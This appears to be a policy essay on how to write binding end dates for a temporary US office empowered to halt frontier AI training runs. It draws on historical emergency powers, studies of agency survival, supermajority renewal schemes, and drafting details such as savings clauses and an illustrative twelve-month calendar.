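Simple arithmetic can show when the safeguard backfires. Let *a* be the chance that a harmful power passes as a permanent law, *b* the chance that it passes as a temporary one, and *r* the chance that legislators later renew it or make it permanent. Ignoring repeal, the power becomes lasting with probability *a* in the first case and *b × r* in the second. Offering an end date therefore makes a lasting power more likely if:

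r > a / b

Suppose the end date doubles the chance of passage from 30 to 60 percent. The break-even renewal rate is then 50 percent. Outside Ohio, the states in Baugus and Bose's sample kept about 89 percent of the boards they reviewed, and at that rate the chance of a lasting power would rise from 30 to 53 percent. The state rate is too high to apply to an AI stop power, because most of those boards were presumably harmless and worth keeping. The formula also leaves out the damage a power can do before its first renewal vote, even if it later lapses, and the good powers that would never have passed without an end date. Still, a legislator who would support an AI stop power only because it expires should first consider how likely the next Congress is to let it expire.

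## How temporary mandates become permanent

Some temporary powers outlast their end dates because the danger persists. Legislators may also renew a mandate because nobody wants to be blamed for ending it, or because the office has taken on new duties that people now rely on. These last two explanations would each leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
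|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | Government grows in a crisis and shrinks only part of the way back | Spending or powers above the level that the earlier trend would have produced |
| Staff and beneficiaries | People whose work or income depends on the body argue for keeping it | Their testimony and lobbying when renewal comes up |
| Fear of blame | Voters blame whoever ended a power for the next disaster | Legislators who doubt the power stop opposing it, especially after an attack |
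| Routine | Renewing takes a signature, while ending takes effort | The same reasons, in the same words, every year |
| Transfer to ordinary law | Legislators copy the powers into a permanent law before they lapse | Matching provisions in the two laws |
| Widening task | The body gains duties unconnected with the original emergency | Duties at renewal that it did not have at the start |

### The ratchet effect

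Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his model, government expands quickly when a crisis begins and stays large while the crisis lasts. It then shrinks, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, much of the American wartime expansion ended with the wars, but part of it remained in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

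A government can be bigger after a crisis than before it without having gone through a ratchet. Suppose an agency's budget of 100 was already growing by 3 percent a year before a crisis. Without the crisis, it would have reached 134 after ten years, so an actual budget of 130 is not evidence of a ratchet. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the crisis, and many governments grew during the twentieth century for other reasons, such as public pensions.

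Higgs also argued that spending is only part of the matter, because the scope and power of government are hard to quantify. He was right, since an order to stop a training run would exercise government power but cost taxpayers almost nothing. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because even if budgets return to their earlier level, a supporter can always point to some legal precedent that survived.

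In his account, a crisis is not enough by itself to produce the ratchet. As the Mercatus Center explains, people's beliefs about what government should do also shape how it responds and what it keeps afterwards. Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall have since extended the model to "compounded" crises, in which several emergencies, real or perceived, contribute to the growth of government, according to Hall (2025). Compounding seems quite likely with AI, because a second break-in could easily happen before the office created after the first had begun to wind down.

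### The energy office that became a department

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States during the Arab-Israeli war. On December 4, President Nixon created a Federal Energy Office to share out scarce fuel and control its price, and put William Simon, the deputy Treasury secretary, in charge. *The Federal Energy Administration* (Anders, 1980) describes how Simon borrowed staff from the Treasury, the Interior Department and the Cost of Living Council. By April 1974 the office had 2,479 employees. Its objectives changed so often that Simon's deputy, John Sawhill, saw no point in setting up a formal reporting system.

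The Arab producers lifted the embargo in March 1974. Nixon nevertheless signed a law on May 7 that turned the office into an independent agency, the Federal Energy Administration, with an end date of June 30, 1976. Congress recognised that the energy problem was long-term, as Anders notes, but gave the agency only two years.

The agency nearly lost its purpose that autumn. President Ford made the Interior Secretary chairman of a new council to coordinate energy policy, and Sawhill, the agency's head by then, resigned after proposing a higher petrol tax. Experienced observers doubted that the agency could survive. Frank Zarb took over in December and, to give it a mission, rebuilt it around price controls, fuel allocation and energy conservation, with a staff of nearly 3,400.

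A December 1975 law then gave the agency many more duties. The agency was to set efficiency standards for household appliances, draw up rationing plans and create a strategic petroleum reserve. It could also order power plants to burn coal. The reserve was to hold 500 million barrels by the end of 1982, more than six years after the agency was due to close.

The 1974 law required the president to recommend, six months before the agency expired, what should happen to it. Ford sent his recommendation on February 16, about six weeks late (Ford 1976, *Letter to the Speaker of the House*). He asked for another 39 months, partly so that the agency could bring its own controls on domestic oil to an orderly end. John Dingell, who chaired the House hearings, gave a different reason, calling the need for effective energy regulation "acute" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Federal Energy Administration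 Act extension*).

In June the House voted for 18 more months and the Senate for 15. By then the two bills contained 24 amendments, according to a White House memo from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976). One group of amendments provided $6.9 billion in loan guarantees and insurance for energy conservation. Its sponsors were Senator Edward Kennedy and 39 colleagues, including half the senators who would negotiate the final text with the House. Because Congress had to pass something before the deadline, the renewal bill was a convenient place to add programmes that had little to do with an embargo.

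The negotiators had not finished by June 30, the agency's last day, so the House voted 283 to 122 for a 30-day extension, as Voteview records, and Ford signed it the same day. That extension also expired, and Ford moved the agency's work to a substitute office by executive order. Two weeks later, a new law extended the agency to the end of 1977. Ford's follow-up order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, describes the agency's existence as "retroactively extended".

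| Law | New end date |
|---|---|
| May 7, 1974 | June 30, 1976 |
| June 30, 1976 | July 30, 1976 |
| August 14, 1976 | December 31, 1977 |
| July 21, 1977 | September 30, 1978 |
| August 4, 1977 | None, because Congress repealed the expiry clause |

The last of these laws created the Department of Energy, which President Carter had promised during his campaign. The department opened on October 1, 1977 and took over the agency's functions and staff. The agency's head became deputy secretary, and its ten regional offices went to a new division that ran the price controls.

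The case is good evidence that the agency's task widened, but weaker evidence that staff kept the agency alive. Zarb did look for a mission, but Congress and Carter had their own reasons for wanting a department. The emergency controls ended in January 1981, when President Reagan abolished what was left of oil price control, but the organisation and its power to collect data lasted. The *Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974* is still partly in force, and government statisticians use it to make energy companies answer surveys.

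### Yearly renewal of national emergencies

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four old national emergencies were still in effect, including the banking emergency President Roosevelt declared in 1933, according to Little. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended them and required new emergencies to be renewed every year. Congress also gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled such powers unconstitutional in 1983. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* recounts that Trump vetoed Congress's 2019 resolution to end his border emergency.

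The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Of these, 47 were still running, meaning they were less than a year old or had a current renewal. Twenty-four of the 47 were more than ten years old, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. By comparison, 32 were in effect in February 2019, according to *How Many Times Trump’s Predecessors Declared a National Emergency* (Lucas 2019). Of the other 44 declarations on the Brennan Center's list, presidents had formally ended 31, and Congress had ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, in 2023. Five had lapsed, six had no recorded renewal or end, and Trump had reinstated one that Biden had ended. Trump has declared another emergency since the June list, over foreign equipment in the power grid.

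The wording of the renewals is the best evidence that they have become routine. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, for the 25th year in a row, on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. President Biden's 2024 notice, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, used the same words. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related sanctions at the Treasury under George W. Bush, wrote that nobody had decided to make the sanctions permanent. "Renewal simply continued", because officials found a lapse unthinkable and a review awkward.

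Governments can also easily add new purposes to long-running emergencies. Wood notes that nobody wrote the 2001 powers with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind. President Obama declared an emergency in 2015 to punish foreign hackers, and in 2023 it became part of the basis for President Biden's executive order on AI.

These figures may reflect deliberate choices. Most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or armed groups, and a president who let one lapse would unfreeze their assets and get nothing in return. The total is also a little misleading, because some of the emergencies that ended had merged into newer ones. A more informative case is the swine flu emergency of 2009, which no president renewed and which lapsed without a decision to end it. Emergencies seem to be renewed routinely only when some office needs them every year, as the Treasury's sanctions staff do.

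### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On November 21, 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Britain enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the Irish Republican Army, let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the Labour home secretary who introduced it, called the powers draconian and limited them to six months.

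Parliament renewed or re-enacted the powers for more than 25 years. From 1983 the Labour Party, by then in opposition, voted against renewal, and Conservative ministers accused it of being soft on terrorism. In 1996, with an election approaching, Labour abstained. The abstention looks like fear of blame, but the IRA had bombed London's Docklands a month earlier, and the attack could also have changed an honest legislator's mind.

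The original danger explains less well why the law became permanent. The main parties in Northern Ireland made peace in 1998, and the Labour government then replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000. By then the law's scope had widened to include international terrorism, which Parliament had added in 1984, and terrorism with no link to Ireland. Ministers gave up the power to exclude people, perhaps the most resented part of the law. Jenkins wrote in his memoirs that he did not regret the 1974 Act, but would have been horrified to learn how long it would last.

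### France's emergency powers in ordinary law

After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on November 13, 2015, President Hollande declared a state of emergency. Police could search homes without a judge's permission, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes without a trial. Parliament extended the emergency six times, until November 1, 2017.

President Macron kept his promise to end the state of emergency by putting weaker versions of its main powers into an ordinary law that took effect as it expired. Under the new law, police need a judge's approval for a search, and the minister can restrict a suspect to a town but not to a house. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches under the emergency and far fewer under the new law, so the safeguards seem to have had some effect.

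The new law's four most contested powers were also set to expire, at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them for seven months, then made them permanent in July 2021. France therefore kept much of what the emergency had allowed, even though the emergency itself ended on a fixed date.

Making temporary powers permanent is not always a failure. Those who want a temporary AI overseer as a stopgap hope that Congress will replace it with permanent law. The French case is worrying because legislators compared the new powers with the harsher emergency powers then in force, rather than with the law before the attacks.

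### Controls on fentanyl-related substances

Traffickers can slightly change a banned drug's molecule to make a new drug that the law does not yet list. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration responded with a two-year order that put all substances closely related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in the most restricted legal category. Congress extended the order on the day it would have expired, and then several more times, usually in spending bills. In 2025 the Senate voted 84 to 16 and the House 321 to 104 to make the controls permanent, and President Trump signed the law that July.

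Here the officials who used the power campaigned to keep it. The DEA and the Justice Department repeatedly told Congress that a lapse would let traffickers sell new variants legally until chemists had studied each one. Few legislators could match the agencies' expertise, and no equally powerful agency was responsible for arguing the other side. Scientists objected that the ban covered untested chemicals, some of which might be harmless or even useful as medicines. The 2025 law made research on these chemicals easier, which partly addressed their objection.

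There were reasons for this beyond bureaucratic self-interest. Tens of thousands of Americans were still dying each year from synthetic opioids, although most of those deaths involved fentanyl itself, which the law already controlled. An AI overseer's staff would have a similar advantage when its mandate came up for renewal, and their jobs would depend on Congress believing them.

### How long agencies live

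In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, tested the belief that government bodies never die. He listed 175 organisations that existed in 1923, most of them bureaus inside cabinet departments, and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. By his calculation, the organisations on his list had died at about half the rate of American businesses.

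David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He tracked agencies through the official government manual and found that 62 percent of those created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. Changes of political control were one of the main causes, as agencies were more likely to be terminated once opponents of the politicians who created them came to power.

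The two counts conflict less than they appear to. Kaufman started with bodies that had survived long enough to be listed in 1923, and he compared only two dates. If the government had opened a hundred wartime offices in 1942 and closed them all by 1947, he would have counted none of those closures. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he counted those that closed early. His sample also included independent agencies and bodies that presidents had set up by order, which are easier to abolish than bureaus that Congress created by law.

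Lewis's figure is the better guide for a temporary AI office, because the office would be new and might well be a standalone agency. But neither count measures what happens to an agency's powers. The Federal Energy Administration closed in 1977, and the next day the same people were enforcing the same price rules in a new department.

### Bodies that closed

The War Production Board handed its leftover work to a successor agency and closed within three months of Japan's surrender. Many of its senior staff had come from industry for the war and had careers to return to. The manufacturers it controlled wanted to make cars and refrigerators again.

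The Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress created in 1989 to deal with failed savings banks, is a peacetime example. It closed or sold 747 of them, with assets of about $394 billion, and anyone could count how many were left. The law required it to shut by the end of 1996, and Congress later made the deadline a year earlier. On December 31, 1995, its remaining work passed to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the permanent insurer of bank deposits.

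Closing a regulator is harder, but Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American airlines' routes and fares since 1938. A 1978 law ended the board's power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and abolished the board at the end of 1984. Its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, had argued for deregulation. The Transportation Department took over the board's remaining duties, including consumer protection.

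All three bodies had somewhere to send unfinished work, and influential people wanted each one to close. That distinguishes them from the energy agency, whose controls protected some small refiners and whose budget bill attracted 40 senators who had a programme to fund. The cases are few and were picked because they ended, so they can't show how often such conditions lead to closure. An AI overseer would also have influential opponents, since most developers would be glad to see it close.

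### Emergencies and democratic decline

Some critics fear that temporary mandates could erode democracy, a greater harm than an office that stays open too long. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021, gives 75 percent.

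These are relative increases. If a democracy's chance of eroding in an ordinary year were a hypothetical 3 percent, its chance in an emergency year would be 4.8 percent under the first estimate and about 5.3 percent under the second. Most democracies under an emergency would still not erode that year.

It is also unclear which way the causation runs. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an attempted coup can damage democracy even if nobody declares an emergency. Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees under the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016, but it had already been pressuring judges and journalists for years. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid decline from 2010, a decade before Viktor Orbán ruled by decree during the pandemic. It also says that Narendra Modi's government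 in India issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree, which suggests that a leader can do much of the damage without a formal emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge the problem in their title, which likens emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three routes from terrorist attacks to democratic decline and tentatively puts less weight on emergency powers than on the growth of the security services and the spread of populist politics. On this evidence, emergencies probably do some harm of their own, but less than the figures of 59 or 75 percent imply.

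The figures are a poor guide to an AI mandate because an overseer would have power over a handful of companies, but not over elections or the courts. The selection problem still applies, though, since the president most eager to invoke a stop power might be one with a grudge against a developer.

### Mandates that last because the need does

However, many dangers last longer than legislators first expect. Oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and the US government was better prepared with an energy department and the beginnings of an oil reserve than it would have been if it had closed its energy agency on schedule. The IRA was still killing people in most of the years when Parliament renewed its temporary law. Counting every renewal as a failure assumes that the first end date was correct, but legislators usually choose that date when they know least about the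 danger.

If legislators renew a power as readily after the threat falls as before, habit or fear explains the renewal better than need does. By that test, the British law looks like a response to need until the late 1990s, but not in 2000. How often a power is used also helps show whether it is needed. Australia repeatedly extended a detention power that federal police had never used, which is hard to defend as a response to need. Frequency of use is a weaker test for AI, because the power to stop training runs might prevent dangerous ones simply by existing, so an overseer that had never issued an order could be either useless or very effective.

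A mandate can also create the need for its own renewal. American oil controls held prices down, which encouraged people to use more oil and gave companies less reason to produce it, so ending the controls suddenly would have been painful. Strict limits on training could have a similar effect. Suppose an overseer capped the size of runs for two years, while computing power per dollar grew 1.3-fold each year and training methods became three times as efficient each year. When the cap ended, a developer with the same budget could start a run with about 15 times as much effective compute as before. Congress might reasonably renew the mandate to avoid that jump, even if the original danger had not grown. An office that only monitored runs would not create this problem, so its end date would be easier to keep.

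## Writing an end date that binds

A statute can set an end date in one sentence, but whether that date binds depends on other clauses that determine who can extend the mandate, what they must know before they vote, and what happens to the office's money, staff, files and orders.

### Length of term

A short term gives the office a reason to behave well, because it will soon need a vote to continue, and it lets legislators decide while they still remember why they created the office. If the term is very short, though, staff spend much of their time preparing testimony, and legislators who vote on the same thing every few weeks tend to stop reading what they are voting on. A long term gives staff time to learn the work, but one as long as Australia's ten years is hardly a safeguard.

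In 1787 Charles Cotesworth Pinckney proposed to the Constitutional Convention that the government could suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, for at most twelve months. The final text omitted the limit, and the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) writes in *The Emergency Constitution* that no surviving record explains why. New York's ratifying convention then suggested a limit of six months, or until twenty days after Congress next met. The 1871 law that let President Grant suspend habeas corpus to fight the Ku Klux Klan kept that power in force only until the end of Congress's next regular session. Tying the end date to the legislature's sessions makes it more likely that legislators will be there to vote when the power is due to expire.

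An AI overseer's term should be long enough for the office to watch at least one large training run from start to finish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives one frontier run a year as its lower figure for a developer. Suppose that run lasts three months and is equally likely to start at any time. The chance that a term of T months covers the whole run is then (T − 3)/12, or 25 percent for six months and 75 percent for twelve. An office with a six-month mandate could easily come up for renewal without having watched a full run.

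### A date or a condition

A mandate can also end when a condition is met, such as the passage of a permanent law or the successful test of a monitoring system. A condition tracks the danger better than a date does, but somebody has to declare that it has been met. An overseer asked to certify that training was now safe would have a reason to refuse, because certifying would close its own office and leave it to blame for the next incident. If legislators had to decide, the mandate could continue simply because they failed to act. Germany's constitution lets its highest state of emergency, for an armed attack, continue until both chambers vote to end it, which Ackerman considers a mistake.

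A fixed end date requires no judgement about when to stop, but it takes no account of events. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and parliament can extend it once, for up to 60 more. Ackerman thinks this ban on further extensions is dangerous, because officials who still face a real emergency on day 151 will be tempted to break the law.

Drafters can combine a fixed date with a condition by making the date the outer limit and letting the condition end the mandate sooner. The clause might end the stop power on a named day or when a permanent law on training runs takes effect, whichever comes first. Nobody can use such a condition to prolong the power.

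### Ending the power by a vote of Congress

Legislators who distrust the president may want the power to close the office at any time by their own vote. For half a century, Congress wrote clauses known as legislative vetoes into its laws. These clauses let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the president's signature.

The case that ended them concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan citizen whose student visa had expired. The immigration service suspended his deportation and reported this to Congress, as the law required, along with 339 similar cases. Three days before the deadline to object, the House passed a resolution opposing the suspensions for six of these people, including Chadha, according to the opinions published by FindLaw.

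In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for Chadha, seven to two. The majority reasoned that the House's vote was in substance legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires legislation to have "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President" (opinion quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*). The House had acted alone and presented nothing to the President. A vote by both chambers would also have failed without presentment. In dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 provisions that the ruling would invalidate, including the clause in the National Emergencies Act that let Congress end an emergency by itself.

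In 1985 Congress rewrote that clause to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that presidents can now use emergency powers much as they please until Congress assembles a veto-proof majority. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

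An automatic lapse avoids the problem because both chambers passed the end date and the president signed it as part of the original law, so nobody has to act when the day comes. A president who wants to keep the power past that date needs majorities in both chambers instead of a third of one. A renewal would give the office authority it otherwise lacked, so by the same reasoning Congress can extend the mandate only by passing a new law, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

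The Court also held that the legislative veto was severable, so the rest of the immigration law survived without it. The executive therefore kept its power without Congress's check. To prevent this, the drafters of an AI mandate should add that the stop power ends if a court strikes down the end date or the renewal rules.

### Rising supermajorities

If a bare majority can keep renewing a power, a governing party may extend it indefinitely. Israel's emergency declarations last at most a year, but when Ackerman wrote, the country had been under one since its founding. His remedy, a "supermajoritarian escalator", requires more votes for each renewal. He designed it for detention without charge after a terrorist attack.

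The table applies his percentages to every seat in Congress, rounding up.

| Stage | How long it lasts | Share needed | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President acts alone | One week, or at most two if Congress is away | None | None | None |
| First approval | Two or three months | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| First extension | Two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Second extension | Two months | 70% | 70 | 305 |
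| Each later extension | Two months | 80% | 80 | 348 |

Keeping an emergency in force for a full year would take six votes, the last three requiring 80 percent majorities. Ackerman does not expect any government to manage that unless attacks continue. He also thinks the rising threshold would change behavior long before then. A president who will soon need his opponents' votes has a reason to use the power mildly. A majority party would find it harder to campaign as the country's only protector. Legislators who had already supported the emergency twice could oppose it the third time without looking weak.

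Some past votes illustrate how high these thresholds are. The 2025 law on fentanyl-related substances won 84 votes in the Senate, enough for any stage, but its 321 votes in the House would have fallen short of 80 percent. In 1976, 283 representatives voted to give the Federal Energy Administration another 30 days, which would have been enough for the 60 percent stage but not the next.

A drafter has to say whether the required share is of all members or only of those who vote. When British MPs kept the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers by 330 to 24, the majority was 93 percent of the votes for and against but only 51 percent of the seats in the House of Commons. South Africa's constitution counts all members. Parliament's first approval of an emergency takes a simple majority and lasts up to three months, and each later extension needs 60 percent of the National Assembly. Ackerman notes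 that the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats when he was writing, so it could have renewed an emergency by itself. A 60 percent rule would have more effect in the US House, where no party has held the required 261 seats since the early 1990s. It would change little in the Senate, because ending a filibuster already takes 60 votes.

### Objections to the escalator

Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), objected that different powers need different time limits, so voting on the whole package every two months would be inefficient. Ackerman, in *This Is Not a War* (2004), accepted that some money might be wasted but kept the single vote. He argued that if legislators could extend some powers and end others, voters would lose track of who was responsible, and agencies would find it easier to keep the powers they wanted. This is a good argument for voting on an AI overseer's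 stop power as a whole. It is weaker for the reporting duties, which could go in a separate law with its own end date.

Cole also pointed out that Congress usually supports the president in a crisis, and that it had never carried out the six-monthly reviews of emergencies that the National Emergencies Act requires. Ackerman replied that the Act sets no consequence if Congress skips a review, whereas emergencies under his proposal would lapse without a vote, so the president himself would demand one. That holds only if the president wants the power. A president who inherited an AI overseer and disliked it could let it expire by not asking for a vote, and the companies would support that.

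In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004) raised a different worry, that the votes would become a formality. They cited research on group polarisation to suggest that large majorities might overwhelm the doubters. Ackerman answered that the research was about juries, whose members are new to making such decisions, while politicians hear competing arguments all day. He added that voters whom the police had detained or put under curfew would complain to their representatives, who could not then treat the vote as routine.

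With AI, the complaints would come from some of the richest companies in the world. At the 80 percent stage, a developer that wanted to end the mandate would need only 21 senators on its side. The same rule that protected Ackerman's detainees, who had no such influence, could give an AI company something close to a veto.

Supermajority requirements also raise a constitutional doubt. Ackerman generally opposes letting one Congress impose them on the next. He makes an exception for detention because the Constitution treats the suspension of habeas corpus as exceptional. Rules for training runs would rest on the ordinary power to regulate commerce, so his exception would not cover them. He also concedes that a simple majority could repeal the scheme in a panic, although he expects legislators to hesitate before destroying a safeguard that their predecessors wrote in calmer times.

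His argument also assumes that the state will survive. He reasons that a terrorist attack may kill a great many people but will not replace the government, so the main long-term danger is a government that becomes too strong. He accepts that when the state might fall, tight limits could take away tools it needs. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity will see it as that kind of threat and will not want 21 senators to be able to restart a dangerous run.

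Two steps would probably be enough for an AI mandate. Congress could guarantee the first renewal bill a prompt vote in both chambers, with limited debate and no filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. Later renewals would not get this guarantee, so they would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and a House rule could require 261 votes there. The House could still waive its rule by simple majority, as it has more than once waived a similar 1995 rule on income-tax increases, but members would have to do so in a public vote.

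### Evidence for the vote

A renewal vote is worth little if the office under review supplies all the evidence. Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and full access to documents. By "opposition" he means the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing side would choose the one it found least objectionable. If the early counts from November's elections are right, giving the opposition a committee majority would require no change to the usual rules for an office that opened in 2027.

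Committees also need someone with the time to check the files. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, did this well in January 2014, when it reported that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. A safer choice is the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head serves a single 15-year term. The office would need technically skilled staff with security clearances, and access to the files from the overseer's first day.

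The reviewer should examine the runs the office allowed as well as those it stopped. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising frontier AI, would have the supervisor record its decisions not to act, because "a power held and never used is the failure banking knows best". These records would also help legislators judge an office that has issued no orders, since they might show that staff found a dangerous result and the company changed its plans after a phone call.

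At the start, the overseer should also publish a few targets for its own work, such as confirming the declared size of every large run to within 10 percent. Legislators could then compare its results with targets it set before knowing how well it would do.

### The last day

Congress often makes funds available until an agency has spent them, which would let the office keep paying people after its powers end. Funds with an end date are safer. Under general budget law, an agency can't make new commitments with them after that date, but it has five more years to pay existing bills. The statute should also reserve a small sum for closing the office, so that someone is left to remove the power meters.

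Staff who lose their jobs when the mandate ends have a reason to argue for renewal, and the best of them may leave months early. Federal agencies can weaken the incentive to seek renewal by hiring people for fixed periods and borrowing others who keep the right to return to their old posts. Retention bonuses would help keep people until the end. *Who Can Say No?* also asks for a cooling-off period before the supervisor's staff can work for a laboratory. That is sensible, but engineers may not accept a one-year government job if they are then banned from working for any frontier developer. The ban could cover only the companies whose runs they had examined.

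Drafters can easily miss the conflict between deleting data when the office closes and keeping records for later review. Ackerman suggests that security services should delete surveillance data when an emergency ends, though he calls this "a partial solution at best". He also wants an opposition-led legislative inquiry to report publicly on the whole emergency within a year. The inquiry needs the files, and so does any company that sues over a stop order. The office should therefore return or destroy model weights and training secrets on its last day, unless a pending case needs them, and seal its decision records with an outside custodian. The statute should set a later date for destroying the sealed files and specify what the National Archives must keep.

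Orders still in force when the law expires need a savings clause, which keeps actions begun under a law valid after it lapses. A general federal statute already preserves penalties for violations committed under a temporary law, unless that law provides otherwise, so a company that ignored a stop order in the final week would still owe the fine. The new statute should add only that a court-approved stop order runs until its own end date, with no extensions. If the overseer can issue 14-day orders and a court can approve up to 80 days in total, no order would outlast the office by more than 80 days. By contrast, surveillance approvals under Section 702 could outlast the surveillance power by nine months.

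A stop order should also end in stages. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the government restored Anthropic's models in June in steps that depended on evidence, and that current AI-stop provisions almost entirely omit this practice. A stop order could state from the start which tests the developer must pass to resume on a few thousand chips, and which to resume on all of them. Otherwise a run could resume at full scale overnight just because a date had passed.

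### A lapse while the danger continues

Congress may miss the deadline because of unrelated disputes, as it did with Section 702. A guaranteed vote makes this less likely, and if the law lapses anyway, court-approved orders would hold the most dangerous known runs for a few weeks. The statute could also let the president revive the stop power for 14 days if new evidence showed an imminent danger within a year of the lapse. Only Congress could extend it further.

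A president might revive the power again and again. Ackerman sees this weakness in the National Emergencies Act, under which a president can respond to a vote of Congress by declaring a new emergency. His scheme would keep the higher vote requirement in place after a lapse and lower it one step every two months. For AI it would be simpler to allow one revival and require a judge to agree that the evidence is new. This leaves a gap if two dangerous runs appear within the year, but the end date would not bind if the power could be revived at will.

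### Companies that wait

A developer might also postpone a risky run until the overseer's powers expire. A large run can take as little as two weeks, so the company could start the day after the powers expire and finish before Congress had arranged a hearing.

A company loses less by waiting for the oversight to expire when the end date is near. Renting 100,000 H100s at this year's average price of $2.82 an hour each costs about $6.8 million a day. Leaving them idle would cost over $2 billion for eleven months, but about $95 million for two weeks. In practice the company would use the chips for other work, so it would mainly lose time against its rivals. Companies are therefore most tempted to wait in the last few months, when a renewal vote is also approaching, and less tempted if they think renewal is likely.

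A drafter can reduce it further by requiring developers to keep reporting to the Commerce Department for six months after its power to stop runs ends. Before the vote on renewal, each developer would also have to declare the large runs it planned for those six months. If the declarations showed several companies waiting to start runs in the same week, legislators would have a strong reason to renew. A company could leave out a run it had not formally approved, but lying to a federal agency is a crime, and chip orders and staff plans would be hard to explain away.

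None of this would prevent a company from waiting and then training lawfully. If the overseer has capped the size of runs, companies will be under more pressure to start as soon as oversight ends. At the rates of progress assumed earlier, the same budget would buy almost four times as much effective computing after a one-year wait. An overseer that caps runs should therefore relax the cap in steps before oversight ends.

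### An illustration: a twelve-month office

The calendar below is an invented example of how these clauses could fit together. It covers runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes five frontier developers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2027 | The office opens with borrowed staff and publishes tests of its own work |
| July 1, 2027 | Developers file their first declarations |
| November 1, 2027 | The office reports to Congress |
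| January 18, 2028 | The Government Accountability Office reports, and developers declare runs planned up to November |
| February 2028 | Committees hold hearings, some of them in secret |
| March 24, 2028 | Deadline for both chambers to vote on a 12-month renewal |
| April 3, 2028 | If the renewal has failed, the office stops hiring and begins to close |
| May 2, 2028 | The stop power lapses, and any orders without court approval end |
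| July 21, 2028 | The last possible court-approved order ends |
| July 31, 2028 | The closing team removes meters and seals the remaining files |
| November 2, 2028 | The reporting duty ends |
| May 2, 2029 | The congressional inquiry publishes its report |
| November 2, 2029 | The custodian destroys the sealed files, except those the National Archives must keep |

The term looks short compared with the length of training runs. If each developer makes one three-month run a year, the chance that a given developer starts and finishes one between July and the end of December is 25 percent. The chance that none of the five does so is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, if their schedules are independent. In that case, the reviewers would have to write their January report without a complete frontier run to judge by. If developers instead make two one-month runs a year, the chance of a complete run from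 any given developer rises to about 83 percent.

The threshold holds up better. If training efficiency triples in a year, by May 2028 a developer will need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match what took 10²⁶ when the office opened, which is still above the threshold of 10²⁵. Even a tenfold gain would only bring the figure down to the threshold. A second year of rapid gains could take it well below, so a renewal should reset the threshold as well as the date. The reset should also consider how developers train models, because *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the end of progress through larger pretraining runs would undermine rules that rely on that progress.

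The electoral calendar is the best reason for choosing May. In 2026 the House had only the week of September 14 to act before breaking until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A mandate that expired in October 2028 would probably lapse during a similar break. In March 2028 the presidential primaries will be under way, but Congress should be in session. A 12-month renewal would then run until May 2, 2029, more than three months after the next president takes office. An 18-month term would give the reviewers more evidence, but it would end five days before the presidential election.

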